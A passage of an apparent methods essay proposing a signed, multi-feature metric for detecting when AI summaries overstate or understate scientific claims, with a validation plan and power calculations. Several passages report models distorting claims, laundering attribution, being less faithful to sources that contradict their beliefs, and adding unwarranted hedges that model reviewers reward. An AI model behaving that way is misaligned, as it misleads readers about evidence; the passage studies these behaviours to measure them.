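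*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) similarly describes scientific claims by their hypothesis, strength, boundary and modal status (such as "possible" or "demonstrated"). The table splits the boundary into population and conditions because a summary can keep one and lose the other.

Attribution needs its own row because summaries often drop it. For *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had language models rewrite about 2,000 news articles as summaries and as stories. Other models then checked the rewrites for six kinds of distortion, including "claim laundering", which means dropping a phrase like "police said" and stating the claim as fact. Claim laundering was common in both forms, but more common in the summaries. When the dropped phrase is also a hedge, such as "the study suggests", the claim should also sound more certain.

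A metric with separate rows for relation and certainty can record a change from "may be associated" to "is associated", which the causal scales for science news miss. It would record a change from "may reduce" to "reduces" as a rise in certainty, with the relation unchanged. That change is still a causal upgrade, and the metric can label it as one whenever the summary states a cause outright and the source doesn't.

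Negative claims fit the same scheme. "Unlikely to damage the liver" and "does not damage the liver" both deny an effect and differ only in certainty.

### When a wider population makes a weaker claim

The metric has to record how the population changed, then use the quantifier and any negation to work out whether the claim became stronger (plus) or weaker (minus). Negation matters because it reverses the effect of widening the population. "All adults benefited" is a stronger claim than "All adults over 65 benefited", but "Not all adults benefited" is weaker than "Not all adults over 65 benefited", because a single 30-year-old who didn't benefit is enough to make "Not all adults benefited" true.

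With averages, neither the wider nor the narrower claim entails the other. A sensible convention is to give the wider claim a plus, because it covers people the study didn't. A narrower claim would get a minus, but it could still be wrong, since an average for everyone over 65 may not hold for women over 80.

If a summary replaces mice with older adults, the metric should mark the population as "replaced" instead of giving it a sign. It should count the replacement as an error because the source has no data on older adults.

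### The falls example as a signed profile

Suppose the source is again "In adults over 65, daily use of the drug may be associated with fewer falls", and the summary is "The drug reduces falls in adults." The profile would be:

| Feature | Source | Summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Association | Cause | + |
| Certainty | Possible | Stated outright | + |
| Population | Adults over 65 | Adults | + |
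| Conditions | Daily use | None given | + |
| Attribution | None | None | 0 |

A perfect entailment test would return one word for this summary, "no". It would return the same word for most other versions of the sentence:

| Restatement | Relation | Certainty | Population | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use of the drug may be associated with fewer falls in adults over 65. | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
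| In adults over 65, daily use of the drug is associated with fewer falls. | 0 | + | 0 | No |
| In adults, daily use of the drug may be associated with fewer falls. | 0 | 0 | + | No |
| In women over 80, daily use of the drug may be associated with fewer falls. | 0 | 0 | − | No |
| In women over 80, daily use of the drug reduces falls. | + | + | − | No |

Each of the last four needs a different edit, and the profile shows which. The original values should stay next to the signs, because changing "over 65" to "over 60" gets the same plus as changing it to "everyone".

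### Why not add the signs up?

Adding the signs would turn a partial order into a ranking. One claim is at least as strong as another if it is at least as strong on every feature:

$$A \succeq B \iff A_f \succeq_f B_f \ \text{ for every feature } f$$

This leaves some pairs of claims that can't be ranked by strength. "The drug may cause bone loss in mice" makes a hedged causal claim, while "The drug is associated with bone loss in humans" claims only an association but doesn't hedge it. The populations also don't overlap.

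Ranking the two claims requires choosing weights, and different weights can reverse the ranking. Suppose an association scores 1 and a cause 2, while certainty scores 1 for possible, 2 for likely and 3 for stated outright. These numbers are invented, and they ignore the populations. With equal weights, the mouse claim scores 2 + 1 = 3 and the human claim 1 + 3 = 4. If the relation counts three times as much as certainty, the mouse claim scores 6 + 1 = 7 and the human claim 3 + 3 = 6.

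The right weights depend on which mistake does more harm. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug may worry most about a false causal claim, while a researcher planning a trial may care more about whether a result came from mice. A single score builds in one of these priorities without showing it. Li also treats claim strength as a partial order and uses a single number only as a diagnostic aid, but didn't test this conceptual argument on real summaries.

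The profile can still give a pass-or-fail result without weights, for example by failing any summary with a plus. That rule treats every kind of strengthening as equally serious, but the assumption is explicit, and a narrower population can't cancel out a false causal claim.

### What if the abstract already overstates the result?

The same paper may state its main result more firmly in one place than in another. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusions of about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the discussion had the lowest average rating. The highest was sometimes for the abstract and sometimes for the conclusions. In the humanities and social science journals, the ratings differed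 little between sections.

One model produced these ratings from one publisher's papers, and no human checked them. Thelwall considered a check unnecessary because the study is about how language models read papers, but a metric meant to protect human readers would need one. When an abstract and a discussion differ, the ratings also don't show whether the abstract overstates the evidence or the discussion is too cautious.

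The metric should therefore name its reference text. If the summariser saw only the abstract, the abstract is the reference, and a summary that copies an overstated abstract is faithful to it. If the summariser saw the whole paper, the metric can collect every statement of the finding and compare the summary with the range:

- If the summary goes further than every statement in the paper, it has strengthened the claim.
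- If it matches the abstract but goes further than the discussion, the metric should report that the summary inherited the stronger wording.
- If it is weaker than every statement in the paper, it has weakened the claim.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* shows how much the choice of reference text can matter. GPT-6-astra rewrote paragraphs without seeing the rest of each paper, and two PhD students then compared 58 original claims and their rewrites with the full papers. They agreed that 48 claims had changed, that 28 of the changes were warranted and that 10 were unnecessary. Many rewrites that weakened a paragraph's claim therefore brought it closer to the evidence in the paper.

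A summariser shouldn't silently correct an abstract that seems wrong, though. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that a summary should report even a mistaken claim as written. Their scheme accepts a clearly separate disclaimer after a faithful report, but counts changing "confirmed" to "claims" as a failure. In their tests, every aligned model was 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points less faithful when a document contradicted the model's beliefs.

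### Caveats elsewhere and acceptable simplification

A summary may put a caveat in a different sentence from the claim it limits. If a summary begins "This study followed adults over 65" and later says the drug was associated with fewer falls, a reader will understand who the result concerns. The metric should therefore gather qualifiers from the whole summary, just as it does from the source.

The metric should let a caveat offset a strengthened claim only if the caveat limits the feature that was strengthened. "More research is needed" at the end of a summary doesn't turn "reduces falls" back into "may be associated with fewer falls". The disclaimers that Zahraei and colleagues accept follow faithfully reported claims, so they don't support using a general disclaimer to excuse a strengthened claim. The metric should also score headlines and opening sentences on their own, since people often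 read them without the rest.

Simplification is harder to judge. A paper may describe its participants as "community-dwelling adults aged 65 or over who could walk unaided". Shortening this to "older people" in a patient leaflet widens the population, but including every entry criterion would make the leaflet hard to read. The metric should record the change, and a separate label should record whether it is acceptable.

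Park and colleagues used two labels of this kind, one for whether a distortion had occurred and one for whether the narrator's assigned perspective justified it. The model judges accepted about a third of the distortions as justified, including more than half of the omissions but fewer than 4% of the lost causal links. The three authors then relabelled 50 cases on which the judges had disagreed. They were unanimous in about four in ten of the cases where the judges disagreed about whether a distortion had occurred. They were unanimous in one in ten of the cases where the judges disagreed about whether it was justified, and their agreement on these was slightly below chance (κ = −0.07).

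Those cases were deliberately difficult, and accepting a change because it reflects a narrator's perspective is different from accepting it because it makes the language plainer. Still, they are a good reason to keep the two labels separate, because merging them would let disagreement about what is acceptable hide the stronger agreement about what changed. A hospital or publisher could write its own rules for acceptable simplifications before scoring any summaries. It might allow "adults over 65" to become "older people" but never "adults".

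### Over-hedging

If a metric penalises only strengthening, a system can easily avoid penalties by hedging every claim. The metric would not penalise "The drug may possibly be associated with fewer falls in some older adults", even if the source were a large trial that showed a clear effect.

Under some prompts, recent models already add qualifications that the paragraph itself doesn't support. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* reports 0.04 such qualifications per 100 words in the original paragraphs, 0.94 after GPT-6-astra revised them to hold up under peer review, and 0.03 after it only polished them. Two annotators checked 60 such qualifications against the full papers. Three models had written these in response to a prompt about reviewers' likely concerns. The annotators agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong.

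Language models acting as reviewers rewarded these additions. When another model deleted only the qualifications, the average overall score fell by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale. Part of the fall may reflect lost content, because scores fell more when the deletions were longer. Four PhD students found the reviewer-focused rewrites harder to read than polished ones and thought the authors sounded less certain. A summariser trained on such scores could end up hedging well-supported findings.

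The metric should also count weakened claims as errors, and report them separately from strengthened ones so that the two don't cancel out. Whether the two errors deserve equal weight is another value judgement. Wrongly doubting an effective treatment can harm patients, and so can exaggerating the evidence for a useless one.

### How errors would add up

Each step depends on the ones before it. As an invented example, suppose the metric matches claims correctly 90% of the time, finds all the relevant qualifiers 80% of the time and compares the features correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole profile is right in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of cases.

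The tested parts give some reason for concern. When other models repeated the claim tracker's work on 762 claims, they showed moderate to good agreement with its labels (κ of 0.49 and 0.62), compared with 0.72 when the same model ran twice. In the check against full papers, the tracker had marked 46 of the 58 claims as retracted. Both annotators called only 18 of them retractions, and at least one annotator did so for 28.

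The pairwise certainty judge that Belem and colleagues built is the best-tested candidate for the certainty row. But they validated it only on pairs that express the same underlying claim, and they note that other uses need separate validation. A bad match would pair two different claims, which their validation doesn't cover. No comparable judge exists for populations.

### A validation plan

The metric would need a test on minimal pairs before anyone used it on real summaries. Chen and colleagues provide a good template, but all their meaning-changing edits strengthen a claim, and none turns an association into a cause. A metric that called every edited sentence stronger would look perfectly sensitive on those pairs. A full test would therefore include both directions of each change:

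| Feature | Strengthening edit | Weakening edit |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | "is associated with" → "reduces" | "reduces" → "is associated with" |
| Certainty | "may reduce" → "reduces" | "reduces" → "may reduce" |
| Population | "adults over 65" → "adults" | "adults" → "adults over 65" |
| Conditions | "daily use" → "use" | "use" → "daily use" |
| Attribution | delete "the authors argue that" | add "the authors argue that" |

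The test also needs controls that preserve the meaning, such as changes to format, formality and clause order. Padding is risky because filler phrases can add claims. In Chen and colleagues' first batch of 46 padded or elaborated items, annotators thought 67.4% changed the strength of the claim. Rewriting the padding prompt three times didn't solve the problem. A program that rejected a fixed list of phrases lowered the rate to 10.9% in a new batch.

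People should then judge which sentence in each pair claims more, without knowing which is the original. They should be able to answer "the same" or "can't compare", because strength is only a partial order. Chen and colleagues decided in advance to require at least 75% agreement for each type of edit. A new test should keep this rule and exclude any type of edit that falls below the threshold.

The results should show, for each feature, how often the metric gives the right sign, the opposite sign or no change, so that a score in the wrong direction doesn't count as a success. After the minimal pairs, the metric should be tested on real summaries with several changes at once, since minimal pairs make matching much too easy.

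Disagreement among human annotators limits what even a successful test can show. Suppose the human labels are right 85% of the time (another invented figure). A perfect metric would then match only 85% of them and appear to be wrong on the rest. The limit would be lower for certainty in ordinary rewrites, where Belem and colleagues' annotators agreed only weakly.

### How many pairs?

Chen and colleagues' results can be used to estimate the size of one comparison. Their judges changed their verdicts for 21.0% of removed hedges and 29.9% of widened populations. Suppose a new test asks whether a single judge really misses more of the hedges. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula for the number of pairs of each type is:

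$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

With $p_1 = 0.210$ and $p_2 = 0.299$, $n$ is about 370. Chen and colleagues had 48 usable pairs for hedges and 34 for populations, so their ranking of these two edits is uncertain.

The test would have to start with more than 370 pairs of each type, because annotators won't confirm every edit. They confirmed 48 of 58 hedge removals and 34 of 42 widened populations, or a little over 80% of each. At that rate, annotators would need to label about 450 pairs of each type. Automatic checks had also rejected 24% of Chen and colleagues' pairs before annotation, so roughly 600 of each type would have to be generated. Pairs made from the same source sentence would each count for less than independent pairs.

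Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer pairs. If one metric caught 21% of dropped hedges and another caught 41%, about 80 pairs for each would be enough. Testing both metrics on the same pairs would usually reduce the number further. A first study could therefore look for large improvements in detecting dropped hedges, widened populations and causal upgrades, and leave finer comparisons until a metric does well enough to justify them.
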